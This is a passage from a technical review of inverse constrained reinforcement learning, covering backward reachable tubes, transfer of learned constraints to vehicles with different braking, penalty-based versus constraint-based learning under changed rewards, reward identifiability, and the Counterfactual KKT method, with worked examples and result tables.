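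The computed tube was larger for the less agile car, and for both cars the learned constraint looked similar to the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited. They limited the number of tasks to about 200 because the game requires training a separate policy for each one.

They also plotted accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over three training runs. Precision is the share of forbidden states that are truly unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe states that the learner forbids. According to the caption, these scores are measured against the obstacle itself, not the tube. A learner that recovered the less agile car's tube perfectly would then have perfect recall but imperfect precision, because the tube is larger than the obstacle. The evidence that the learned set matches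 the tube is therefore mainly the visual comparison.

Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the tube because they mostly used agile systems. An agent that can stop or turn away instantly has a tube no larger than its failure set. On the 5 × 5 grid of Chou, Berenson and Ozay, for example, the agent chooses a new direction at every step, so it can avoid the forbidden cells from any safe cell.

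### Using the learned set on the same vehicle

The tube can be more useful than the failure set for an agent that moves as the expert did. A safety filter given only the tree's location may not react until the car is 30 metres away at 20 m/s, when braking can no longer prevent a crash. A filter given the tube brakes at 40 metres.

Qadri and colleagues also expect the tube to speed up the search for a good policy, because the learner has fewer policies to consider. They did not test this, and their reason does not favour the tube over the failure set, because Lemma 4.1 shows that the two permit the same policies. A better reason is that the tube penalises the learner as soon as it takes an action that makes a crash unavoidable. With the failure set, the penalty comes only at the crash, and the learner must work out which of its earlier actions caused it.

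Yang and Sibai relied on the theorem when they took the labels for their control barrier function from the constraint game. With these labels, the filtered system entered an unsafe state in none of the runs with a robot and a round obstacle, 0.2 percent of the pendulum runs and 1.8 percent of the car runs. On the quadrotor, the rate was 17.1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for a filter trained on the true labels. Part of this gap came from a training shortcut that searched a coarse grid of possible controls, and without it the rate was 9.3 percent.

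Their first test also shows the effect of poor coverage. The robot could stop instantly, so its tube was the obstacle itself. The experts' paths all passed close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint also forbade areas farther away that no expert had visited.

### Moving the constraint to a different vehicle

The tube depends on the brakes as well as on the tree. Suppose a learner has recovered the first car's tube exactly, and an engineer installs it in cars with different brakes. The table shows what happens at 20 m/s. A simple filter brakes only when the car reaches the edge of the learned tube, while a planner uses the new car's braking ability to make sure the car never has to enter the tube.

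| New car's maximum deceleration | Its own tube | Learned set | With a simple filter | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 40 m | Safe, but brakes too early | Safe, but brakes too early |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m | Safe | Safe |
| 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 40 m | Hits the tree at about 14 m/s | Safe, brakes at 80 m |

For the car with better brakes, the learned set is too restrictive. The car has to slow down as gently as the old one, so it needs 4 seconds instead of 3 to cover the last 40 metres. The problem can be much worse if the extra forbidden states block the only way to a goal, because, as Qadri and colleagues note, there may then be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

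For the car with worse brakes, the old tube is under-restrictive as a state-by-state check, but a planner can still use it safely. To stay out of the old tube all the way to the tree, the weaker car has to start braking at 80 metres, where its own tube begins. Qadri and colleagues expected a further loss of reward when a constraint moves from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. Their lemma rules this out if, as they assume, the old tube lies inside the weaker car's tube. The old tube then lies between the failure set and the weaker car's tube, so it permits the weaker car the same policies as either of them.

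If one car brakes better and the other steers better, each can escape from some states where the other cannot avoid failure, so neither car's tube contains the other's. A set learned from one car and used as a simple filter for the other then forbids some safe states and allows some from which failure is unavoidable. With a planner, the set is safe but may still forbid too much. In 2025, Yue and colleagues studied when an inferred constraint still leads to a nearly optimal policy in a new environment.

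### Recovering the failure set

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each system, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. Every tube contains the failure set, so if the constraints are learned perfectly, their intersection also contains it.

How close the intersection comes to the failure set depends on the most agile system. For cars that brake at 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s², the tubes at 20 m/s are 80, 40 and 20 metres long, so the intersection is 20 metres long and the two cars with weaker brakes do not shorten it. Shortening the intersection to 1 metre would require a car that brakes at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

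Taking the intersection also lets one network correct another that wrongly forbids a safe state. But if any network wrongly permits a dangerous state, the combined constraint permits it too. If each of five networks independently had a 5 percent chance of missing a given dangerous state, the combined constraint would have a 23 percent chance of missing it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which dynamics to choose for demonstrations, although its learner infers a reward instead of a constraint. In one experiment, an algorithm chose among ten dynamics over 100 demonstrations. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them did not help. When they varied irregularly, the algorithm favoured dynamics whose learned rewards worked well in most of the others, and also one that differed greatly from the rest.

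*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), the closest later test of learning safety from several systems, starts with a known failure set. It trained a safety filter for two-armed robots that had to avoid an obstacle while doing tasks such as stacking blocks. The filter received a description of each robot's body and motion, and learned which states would lead to a collision for that robot. On robots absent from training, filters trained on one robot reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1 to 54.4 percent, and filters trained on four robots reduced it to 49.8 percent. The difference between training on one robot and on four is smaller than the standard deviation between trained filters, which was about 8 points. On one of the five robots, the collision rate rose from 51.6 to 56.0 percent. Even a learner that recovered the failure set perfectly would still have to work out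 the tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, for a new body.

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. In the braking example, one could require the constraint to depend on position alone. A driver who creeps towards the tree at 1 m/s can stop within 10 centimetres, so a single slow approach shows that nearly every position before the tree is safe. This gets closer to the failure set than the car with brakes of 200 m/s² did. The new car then needs only its own stopping distance. But a constraint on position cannot express a rule that depends on speed, such as keeping a longer distance from other cars on a motorway.

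An expert that reacts before it has to can also reveal the obstacle. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, studied teams of robots in which one robot knows about an obstacle and another has to infer it by watching. Each robot's safety filter corrects its planned movement so that the margin $h$ does not shrink too quickly:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\, h(s_t) .$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor. For a round obstacle with centre $\theta$ and radius $r$, the margin is $\|s - \theta\|^2 - r^2$. The direction of the correction shows where the obstacle lies relative to the robot, but not how far away it is. The distance can be calculated from the robot's actual movement, because a filter that makes the smallest correction needed lets the margin shrink exactly as fast as the rule allows. Nguyen and colleagues proved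 that one correction is enough to find the centre if the robot can move freely in every relevant direction and the observer knows the planned movement, the dynamics, the radius and $\gamma$.

For example, suppose a robot at position 0 on a line plans to move 3 metres but moves only 2, with $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The observer solves

$$(2 - \theta)^2 - 1 = 0.5\,(\theta^2 - 1) ,$$

which gives 1 or 7. The obstacle must lie ahead of the robot, so its centre is at 7 metres. The robot is still 4 metres from the obstacle's edge, and if it can stop at will, it is nowhere near the tube. The result depends heavily on knowing the filter, however. If the observer wrongly assumed that $\gamma$ was 0.25, the same movement would place the obstacle at 15 metres.

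## Learning a penalty instead of a constraint, and what happens when the reward changes

When an expert avoids a rewarding route, a learner can infer a penalty on that route instead of a constraint. It subtracts the penalty from the known reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the result. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proposed this in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a simpler way to do constraint inference. One of their examples was power networks, where records of the existing, partly human control show safe but suboptimal behaviour. A new controller should earn more reward without becoming less safe.

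### Removing one level of the optimisation

The constraint game of Konwoo Kim and colleagues consists of three nested searches. For a single task, the learner solves

$$\max_{c} \; \max_{\lambda > 0} \; \min_{\pi} \; \Big[ J_{r - \lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r - \lambda c}(\pi) \Big] .$$

The learner has to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ for every cost function $c$ it considers, although the two appear only as a product. On the four routes, a cost of 1 on A with a multiplier of 1.5 has the same effect as a cost of 1.5 with no multiplier. Either way A is worth 8.5, so the agent prefers B at 9. Hugessen and colleagues therefore dropped the multiplier:

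$$\max_{c} \; \min_{\pi} \; \Big[ J_{r - c}(\pi_E) - J_{r - c}(\pi) \Big] .$$

They proved that the two problems have the same optimal value if the class of cost functions is a convex cone, which here means that if it contains $c$, it also contains $\lambda c$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ in the first problem gives the second, so dropping the multiplier cannot raise the optimal value. Dropping it cannot lower the value either, because the class already contains $\lambda c$.

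A neural network whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, does not meet this condition because it cannot represent a large penalty. A network with unbounded output does meet it, but then the safety guarantee of Konwoo Kim and colleagues does not apply, because its proof requires a bounded class. Hugessen and colleagues reply that deep neural networks often fall outside that guarantee anyway.

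If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, the simpler problem is ordinary IRL, so researchers can use existing IRL algorithms, including some that learn entirely from recordings.

### Results on five simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on the five robots in Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark, with five training runs per robot. They measured how many episodes contained a violation and how much reward the robot collected before its first violation. They compared two versions of their method with the benchmark's maximum entropy ICRL method.

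The basic version had fewer violations than ICRL, a statistically significant difference on three of four summary statistics. The improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. Most of its gain in reward came from penalising any cost the network assigned to states in the demonstrations, where the cost should be zero because the expert is safe. It also estimated future reward and future cost separately, since the reward stays fixed while the learned cost keeps changing, and it periodically reset part of the network to help it adapt.

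Earlier work suggested that ICRL copes better with flawed demonstrations, so Hugessen and colleagues trained the half-cheetah on data in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of trajectories broke the constraint. Both methods ended with almost no violations. The penalty method earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only at 20 percent.

These results do not show that removing the multiplier caused the improvement, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues ran ICRL with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied greatly between training runs. Every test used the original reward, so none showed whether a learned penalty still works after the reward changes.

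### A ban and a penalty under a new reward

The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which it does not. Route A passes through a state $s$ and earns 10, route B avoids $s$ and earns 9, and the expert always takes route B. The learner can explain this choice by banning $s$ or by charging a penalty of $1 + \eta$ for entering it, where $\eta$ is any positive number. In a new task, route A still earns 10 but route B earns only $9 - 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the penalty is 1.5, and an agent under the ban and an agent under the penalty behave as follows.

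| Task | Route through $s$, after the penalty | Detour | Agent with the ban | Agent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 | 9 | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| New | 8.5 | 8 | Takes the detour | Enters $s$ |

Despite the penalty, the agent will go through $s$ whenever that route earns over 1.5 points more than the detour. SafeQIL, the 2026 method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, has a similar weakness because it combines reward and safety in a single value.

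A larger penalty would be safer, but training on the original task does little to produce one. In the simplified game, every penalty above 1 makes the best policy match the expert's, so all of them score equally well. If the learner's policy is partly random, the penalty keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes enters $s$. Under the maximum entropy model with $\beta = 1$, an agent choosing between these two routes enters $s$ 38 percent of the time at a penalty of 1.5, 1.8 percent at 5 and about 0.01 percent at 10. The penalty therefore grows more slowly as it gets larger. Its final size depends on the original rewards and the length of training, not on how harmful $s$ is.

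Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the old penalty as the cost in a constrained problem and finding a new multiplier, instead of subtracting the penalty from the new reward. In the example, any multiplier above 1.33 makes the agent take the detour again. They conclude that learning a penalty loses nothing in transfer, but they did not test this.

Liu and colleagues object that recovering the cost from a corrected reward requires the original multiplier, and that finding that multiplier is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. But the engineer doesn't seem to need the multiplier when the learned penalty is proportional to the true cost. A hard constraint forbids the same states whether their cost is 1 or 1.5. For a soft constraint, the engineer can use the expert's average total penalty as the budget. If the expert tailgates for the permitted 3 seconds per trip and the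 penalty is 2 points per second, a budget of 6 points gives the right limit.

A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero for safe states. With a budget of zero, even a tiny positive output would ban a safe state, so the engineer has to choose a threshold below which a penalty does not count.

Neither a ban nor a penalty on A helps with D, which the learner still permits.

### Fewer samples but weaker safety

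Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches formally in 2025. They call the penalty approach inverse reward correction. A correction is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for the corrected reward. They compared how many samples a learner needs to estimate the set of feasible corrections and the feasible cost set that Yue, Li and Liu defined in 2024, assuming that it can query any state-action pair and observe both the next state and the expert's choice in the current one. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, these numbers are enough:

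$$n_{\text{correction}} \approx \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2 |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4 \alpha^2}, \qquad n_{\text{constraint}} \approx \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2 |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6 \alpha^2} .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S||A|$ is the number of state-action pairs, $\alpha$ is the desired accuracy, and $\sigma$ depends on the task. The second number contains an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 at a discount factor of 0.7, 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute this factor to having to estimate which actions would earn more reward than the expert's, since those are the ones that need a cost. Both formulas are upper bounds, so the ratio between them does not prove that constraint inference always needs that many more samples.

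They illustrate the danger of a changed reward with a grid two cells wide and five cells high. The agent starts at the bottom left and receives 10 points for reaching the top left, with a discount factor of 0.7. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden. From the cell just below it, going straight up is worth 4.9 points and the detour through the right column is worth 2.401. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell lowers the value of going straight up to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour.

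If the reward at the goal is $R$, going straight up through the forbidden cell is worth $0.49R - 3$ and the detour is worth $0.2401R$. The agent enters the forbidden cell once $R$ exceeds about 12, so the penalty stops keeping it out after an increase of about 20 percent. Yue and colleagues used a reward of 20 and also made some moves random. Going straight up was then worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046.

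For hard constraints, they proved that an inferred cost function continues to prevent certain violations in a new task, whatever the reward. The guarantee covers state-action pairs that the expert avoids in *both* tasks despite their higher reward. On the four routes, the only pair the expert avoids despite a higher reward in the original task is A. If C later earns 12 and D earns 13, the expert takes C, and the only forbidden route that would earn more is D. No pair meets the condition in both tasks, so the guarantee covers nothing here, not even D, which earns more than the expert's route only in the new task.

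Yue and colleagues also gave conditions under which a transferred cost function leads to nearly optimal behaviour. Their theorem assumes that the function already works well with the new reward in the old environment, and bounds the additional loss from changing the transition probabilities. It therefore doesn't show that a constraint inferred under one reward will work under another.

### What the transfer experiments found

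Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 7 × 7 grids. Reaching the goal earned 1 point during learning and 2, 7, 7 or 15 points in the new tasks, depending on the grid, and the share of random moves rose from 5 to 10 percent. Reward correction learned faster in the original tasks, but its policies entered forbidden cells in the new ones. Policies trained with the inferred cost functions reached zero cost in the new tasks, and their reward approached the expert's.

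They then changed only the reward on one grid, with a soft constraint that allowed an expected cost of 0.015.

| Reward at the goal | 1 (original) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Learned cost function | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Results were similar for the half-cheetah when its rewards were raised by 10 percent and noise was added to its observations. The reward correction again reached zero violations sooner in the original task but did not prevent violations in the new one. Because the rewards and observations changed together, this test does not show how much of the failure came from the change in reward.

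These comparisons add the old correction to the new reward. They do not test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal to reuse that correction as a constraint with a new multiplier, which might have prevented many of the violations.

An inferred cost function can also fail if the constraint is soft. In another example by Yue and colleagues, ignoring discounting, entering a cell has a true cost of 1, the learner infers 0.85, and the budget is 0.8. Both costs rule out a path that always enters the cell. If the move into the cell later succeeds only 90 percent of the time, the path has an inferred cost of 0.765, which is within the budget, but a true cost of 0.9, which is not. An agent could get the same result without any change in the environment by choosing the path with probability 0.9. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that other changes in how a system moves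 can make even a correctly learned hard constraint too strict.

### A known constraint can hide the reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraint and must infer the reward. Even unlimited demonstrations leave some ambiguity, because adding $v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$ to the reward, for any function $v$, never changes which policy is best. This addition, called potential shaping, also left the cost ambiguous in the multi-task constraint game. Without a constraint, an expert who follows the maximum entropy model reveals its reward up to potential shaping.

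Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that this is no longer true in general when a constraint is active, meaning that the expert's behaviour reaches the limit exactly. Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2, and the expert may use the second action at most 75 percent of the time. With one state, potential shaping only adds a constant to both rewards, so the learner could normally recover the difference of 2. Without the limit, the expert would use the second action 88 percent of the time, so the constraint is active and holds the expert at 75 percent.

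An expert with no limit uses the second action 75 percent of the time if the difference in reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. With the limit, any larger difference also produces 75 percent, because the limit prevents the expert from using the action more. The learner can therefore infer only that the difference is at least 1.10. If someone later removes the limit, a learner that chose 1.10 stays at 75 percent, while one with the true reward would move to 88 percent.

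A learner that ignores the limit would infer the corrected reward, which includes a penalty of 0.90 on the second action. If that action's original reward then rises from 2 to 3, an agent with this penalty chooses it 89 percent of the time and breaks the limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a learned reward works for every limit and for small changes in the transition probabilities only if the learner knows the true reward up to a constant. One way to ensure this is to restrict the possible rewards in advance, so that no difference between two of them looks like potential shaping or like the constraint's cost. They tested this on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas and gave the learner the expert's exact occupancy measure. The table shows how far the learned policy fell short of the best one, counting both reward and entropy.

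| What the learner assumed | Shortfall with the limits in place | Shortfall with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits, rewards only at the edge of the grid | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| Known limits, rewards anywhere | Below 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| No limits, rewards only at the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No limits, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Of the two learners that ignored the limits, the more flexible one imitated the expert better in the original task but did worse once the limits were removed. It had more freedom to represent the limits as part of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later contributed to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which examines which dynamics to choose for demonstrations. The number of demonstrations its guarantee requires grows at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics are available.

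### When both the reward and the constraint are unknown

Suppose a learner sees an expert use the second action 75 percent of the time and knows neither the rewards nor the limit on that action's use. The expert may have no limit and a reward difference of 1.10 between the actions, or a limit of 75 percent and any larger difference. If an engineer adds 1 point to the second action's reward, the agent may now use it 89 percent of the time under the first explanation, but must stay at 75 percent under the second. More recordings of the same expert cannot show which explanation is right.

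If the expert follows the maximum entropy model under a soft constraint, the demonstrations determine the corrected reward $r - \lambda c$ up to potential shaping. This is enough to imitate the expert in the original task, but it does not show how much of the correction reflects the expert's preferences, which may change with the task, and how much reflects a rule that should continue to apply.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several methods that learn both the reward and the constraint, and each needs a further assumption to separate them. Park and colleagues (2019) divided each demonstration into segments and assumed that the expert pursues a single goal state in each. Liu and Zhu (2022) assumed that reward and cost are weighted sums of known features, which makes the constraint unique for a given reward. Jang and colleagues (2023) described the task with hand-selected features,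 then attributed as much behaviour as possible to those features and the rest to the constraint. If the features omit a preference, this method can misclassify it as a prohibition.

Experts with different preferences can provide some of the missing information, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. If five experts with different tastes all use an action exactly 75 percent of the time, a shared limit is a more plausible explanation than the same difference in reward for all five. Their behavior gives weaker evidence of a hard ban on a route as unattractive as D.

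A learner that makes no assumptions about the experts' preferences can still fall back on CoCoRL, which proves that mixtures of the demonstrated policies are safe even when the rewards and the constraint are unknown.

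## Generating evidence about unvisited states from a learned model: Counterfactual KKT

A learner can also look for evidence about states the expert never visited by simulating trajectories that reach them. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Counterfactual KKT, which uses safe demonstrations to learn a model of how a system moves. It then searches this model for trajectories that are near the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In 2018, Chou and colleagues drew the same inference from trajectories that outperformed the demonstrations, but they knew the equations of motion. Counterfactual KKT needs neither those equations nor the form of the constraint, though it does need a known, differentiable reward.

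The method first fits a neural network $\hat f$ to the recorded steps. The network predicts the next state from a state $x_t$ and an action $u_t$, and training minimises the average squared error.

### What optimality shows about a limit

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions normally hold wherever no small permitted change would improve the objective. Suppose a driver chooses a speed $x$ in metres per second and has a reward of $r(x) = -(x-30)^2/2$, which is highest at 30. An unknown speed limit $\theta$ requires $c(x) = x - \theta \le 0$. The conditions are

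$$-r'(x) + \lambda\, c'(x) = 0, \qquad c(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the limit holds the driver back. If the driver travels at 25, the slope of the reward is 5, so the first condition, stationarity, gives $\lambda = 5$. The last condition, complementary slackness, then requires $c(25) = 0$, so the limit must be 25. If the driver travels at 30, the slope and the multiplier are both zero, and any limit of 30 or more fits.

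In a whole trajectory, each action also affects later states, so the conditions include a second multiplier, $\nu_t$, for the equation of motion at each step. The learned model enters the conditions through this equation.

If the form of the constraint is known, the learner can solve for its parameters directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with an integer program, using one demonstration for each of four simulated robots. They estimated the squared radius of an obstacle for a swimmer and a quadcopter. The swimmer's estimate was 0.0484 against a true value of 0.04, and the quadcopter's matched the true value of 64. A half-cheetah and an ant each had to stay above a position of −3, and the estimates were −2.98 and −2.05. The ant's estimated constraint was too strict, which Zhang and colleagues link to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less closely.

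The learned model matters little in these tests. The half-cheetah's limit cannot lie above any recorded position, because the demonstration is safe. If any multiplier is positive, complementary slackness makes the limit equal to the position at that step. An exact solution is therefore the robot's furthest-back recorded position. The model only helps to show whether the reward favored moving further back.

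### Simulating trajectories that earn more

For a constraint of unknown form, Zhang and colleagues train a second neural network, $\hat c$, whose output is positive for forbidden states. The KKT conditions provide information only at recorded states, so the learner generates its own evidence about others:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's actions in 64 different ways, and use $\hat f$ to simulate the results from the same starting state. Simulate the expert's own actions too, as a baseline.
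3. Score each simulation by its discounted reward over the 24 steps, plus an estimate of the future reward from its final state.
4. Keep the simulations that score higher than the baseline. These are the counterfactuals.

The estimate of future reward comes from a third network, trained on the reward the expert collected after each recorded state. Without this estimate, the learner might keep a trajectory that gains reward for 24 steps but ends in a state where little further reward is likely.

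Zhang and colleagues proved that every counterfactual contains a forbidden state if the expert is globally optimal, the model is exact, and the future reward is the most that a safe agent could earn from the final state. If all 24 steps in a counterfactual were safe, the expert could have taken them, continued safely and earned more than it did, which contradicts its optimality.

Training then raises the average output of $\hat c$ along each counterfactual to at least a margin $m$. With $w_k = 1$ for the simulations it keeps and 0 for the rest, the loss is

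$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k} \sum_k w_k \max\Big\{ m - \frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=0}^{23} \hat c\big(x_h^{(k)}, u_h^{(k)}\big),\; 0 \Big\}^2 .$$

The proof shows that at least one state on a counterfactual is forbidden, but the loss pushes up the average for all the states on it. The loss can therefore make the learner forbid safe states.

### Why the method needs both kinds of evidence

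A second loss applies the KKT conditions to the recorded steps. For each step, define

$$\hat L_t = -r(x_t,u_t) + \tilde\lambda_t\, \hat c(x_t,u_t) + \tilde\nu_t^\top \big[\hat f(x_t,u_t) - x_{t+1}\big] .$$

The loss, with the default weights, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \|\nabla_{x_t,u_t} \hat L_t\|^2 + 10 \max\{\hat c, 0\}^2 + 0.01\,(\tilde\lambda_t \hat c)^2 + 0.1\,|\hat c| \Big] .$$

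The first term penalises departures from stationarity, the second penalises forbidding anything the expert did, and the third penalises violations of complementary slackness. The last term discourages the network from placing every recorded state far inside the safe region. The multiplier $\tilde\lambda_t$ is 100 times a logistic function of $\hat c$, so it grows as a state approaches the boundary.

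This loss ignores how the multipliers of successive steps depend on each other. When Zhang and colleagues included that dependence, training broke down numerically on two of the five robots in their main tests and produced policies with very low reward on the others.

To see what each loss contributes, they measured the share of recorded transitions from other policies that the learned constraint permitted. With the counterfactual loss alone, it permitted none on any robot. With the KKT loss alone, it permitted too many on four of the five robots. For an ant with a speed limit, it permitted 99.2 percent, although only 77.4 percent were safe. With both losses, it permitted 68.1 percent for the same ant. Averaged over the robots, the gap between the share permitted and the share that was safe was 53 percentage points with the counterfactual loss alone, 23 with the KKT loss alone and 12 with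 both.

The combined method still permitted too small a share on every robot. The last term of the KKT loss may be part of the reason, because it pulls the boundary towards the recorded states even where the expert had no reason to approach the true limit.

### Comparison with recordings of unsafe behaviour

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier offline method that gets its evidence from recordings of other policies. The method looks for occupancy measures, called superior distributions, that would earn more reward than the expert's. The survey by Liu and colleagues explains that each of these must include at least one forbidden state-action pair. In each distribution, the learner therefore assigns a cost to a pair that the expert never used. It also favours sparse constraints and stays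 close to the recorded behaviour. Quan and colleagues report that the method recovered constraints more accurately than its competitors and worked in high-dimensional environments.

The recordings may include violations, but the unsafe steps are not labeled. Suppose the recordings contain trips along all four routes. A policy that takes A on 90 percent of trips and D on the rest earns 9.5 on average, more than the expert's 9. Forbidding A is enough to explain why the expert did not follow this policy or any other policy that earns more than 9, because no mixture of B, C and D does. The learner can therefore permit D even if some recorded trips along D ended in a crash.

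Zhang and colleagues compared Counterfactual KKT with the method of Quan and colleagues in four simulated mazes. Counterfactual KKT received about 30,000 safe steps per maze, and the other method received the same steps plus another 7,000 that could include violations. In the table, overlap is the area that both the learned and the true constraint forbid, divided by the area that either forbids. The violation columns give the percentage of time steps a robot spent in the forbidden area while following a path planned with each constraint.

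| Maze | Overlap: Quan and colleagues | Overlap: Counterfactual KKT | Violations: Quan and colleagues | Violations: Counterfactual KKT | Violations: true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

Even a planner with the true constraint caused some violations, because the robot cut corners. The overlap scores are somewhat generous to both methods, because Zhang and colleagues marked as forbidden the 15 percent of positions that each method scored highest. The comparison therefore tests how well each method ranks positions, not where it would draw the boundary itself.

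The harder tests used five simulated robots, with 50,000 expert steps for each. The next table gives the average number of violations per 1,000-step episode over ten training runs.

| Robot | True constraint | Quan and colleagues | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
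| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT also earned more reward on the second ant and the hopper, but less on the other three robots. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with two imitation methods, SMODICE and IQ-Learn. SMODICE had fewer violations on the walker, at 37.6, but earned much less reward. IQ-Learn almost never broke the constraint in the wide maze, but it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

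Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint learner only on safe data, but they trained the final robot policies using 200,000 further steps from possibly unsafe policies, after removing the steps that the learned constraint forbade. The robot results therefore show that safe data can be enough to learn a useful constraint, but not that the whole procedure can work without unsafe data.

### Errors in the learned model

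Zhang and colleagues analysed how model errors affect the version with a constraint of known form. Let $\psi$ be the weights of the dynamics network, and let $z(\psi)$ contain the recovered parameters and all the multipliers. The equation $F(z,\psi) = 0$ collects the optimality conditions of the fitting problem. Near the learned weights $\hat\psi$, they derive the bound

$$\|z(\psi) - z(\hat\psi)\| \le \big\| (\nabla_z F)^{-1} \nabla_\psi F \big\| \, \|\psi - \hat\psi\| + O\big(\|\psi - \hat\psi\|^2\big) .$$

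According to this bound, a small error in the weights causes at most a roughly proportional error in the constraint.

The proof requires the matrix $\nabla_z F$ to be invertible, but it never is in the system they describe. They assign one multiplier to $\lambda c = 0$ and others to $c \le 0$ and $\lambda \ge 0$. At each step, raising one multiplier and adjusting another leaves every equation unchanged, so the solution is not unique. Removing the redundant multipliers might rescue a similar result. The proof also assumes a smooth dynamics model, but the networks they describe use ReLU activations, which have kinks.

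In the tests with one unknown parameter, a small model error might not change the estimate, because the most extreme recorded state determines it. A large error could lead the learner to conclude that no constraint was limiting the reward, and the demonstration would then only bound the parameter.

There is no such analysis for the neural version, but Zhang and colleagues checked its counterfactuals against the true constraints. On every robot, at least 92 percent of the counterfactuals contained a forbidden state, and between 75 and 100 percent of all the states along them were forbidden. However, the model predicted these states, and the check doesn't show whether a real robot would have reached them.

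None of the half-cheetah counterfactuals broke the position limit at the first step, but about 90 percent of their later states did. The selected windows may all have started right beside the limit, or the model may have predicted impossibly large jumps.

Large jumps are a realistic concern because the simulations do not stay close to what the expert did. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the noise in the robot tests had a standard deviation of 2. If the expert's action is 0, about 62 percent of the noisy actions end up at −1 or 1. After 24 steps, the simulated robot may be far from any state where the model was accurate. Doubling the length of the simulations to 48 steps increased the average number of violations on all five robots, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

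The model's slopes must be accurate as well as its predictions, because the KKT conditions depend on slopes. Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing the known reward with a learned one. On the half-cheetah, a network fitted only to reward values led to 133.5 violations per episode, and one fitted to the slopes as well led to 51.1. They fitted the dynamics model only to predict states, so its slopes may have similar errors.

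### Doing without a learned dynamics model

Peng and Billard get their evidence from a simulator, where they mark states on higher-reward trajectories as unsafe if they are far from the demonstrations. Their learner keeps marked states from earlier rounds in memory, so that it still treats them as unsafe after its policy has learned to avoid them.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to infer stricter speed limits from 30 demonstrations. The overlap with the true constraint was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the neural-network method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues published in 2021, and the share of unsafe steps was 3.5 percent, compared with 28.1 percent. In another test, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders. The learned constraint covered 94 percent of the forbidden space, but only 48 percent of the space it ruled out was actually forbidden. The resulting policy was unsafe in fewer than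 1 percent of steps, but this figure doesn't measure how much safe space the policy gave up.

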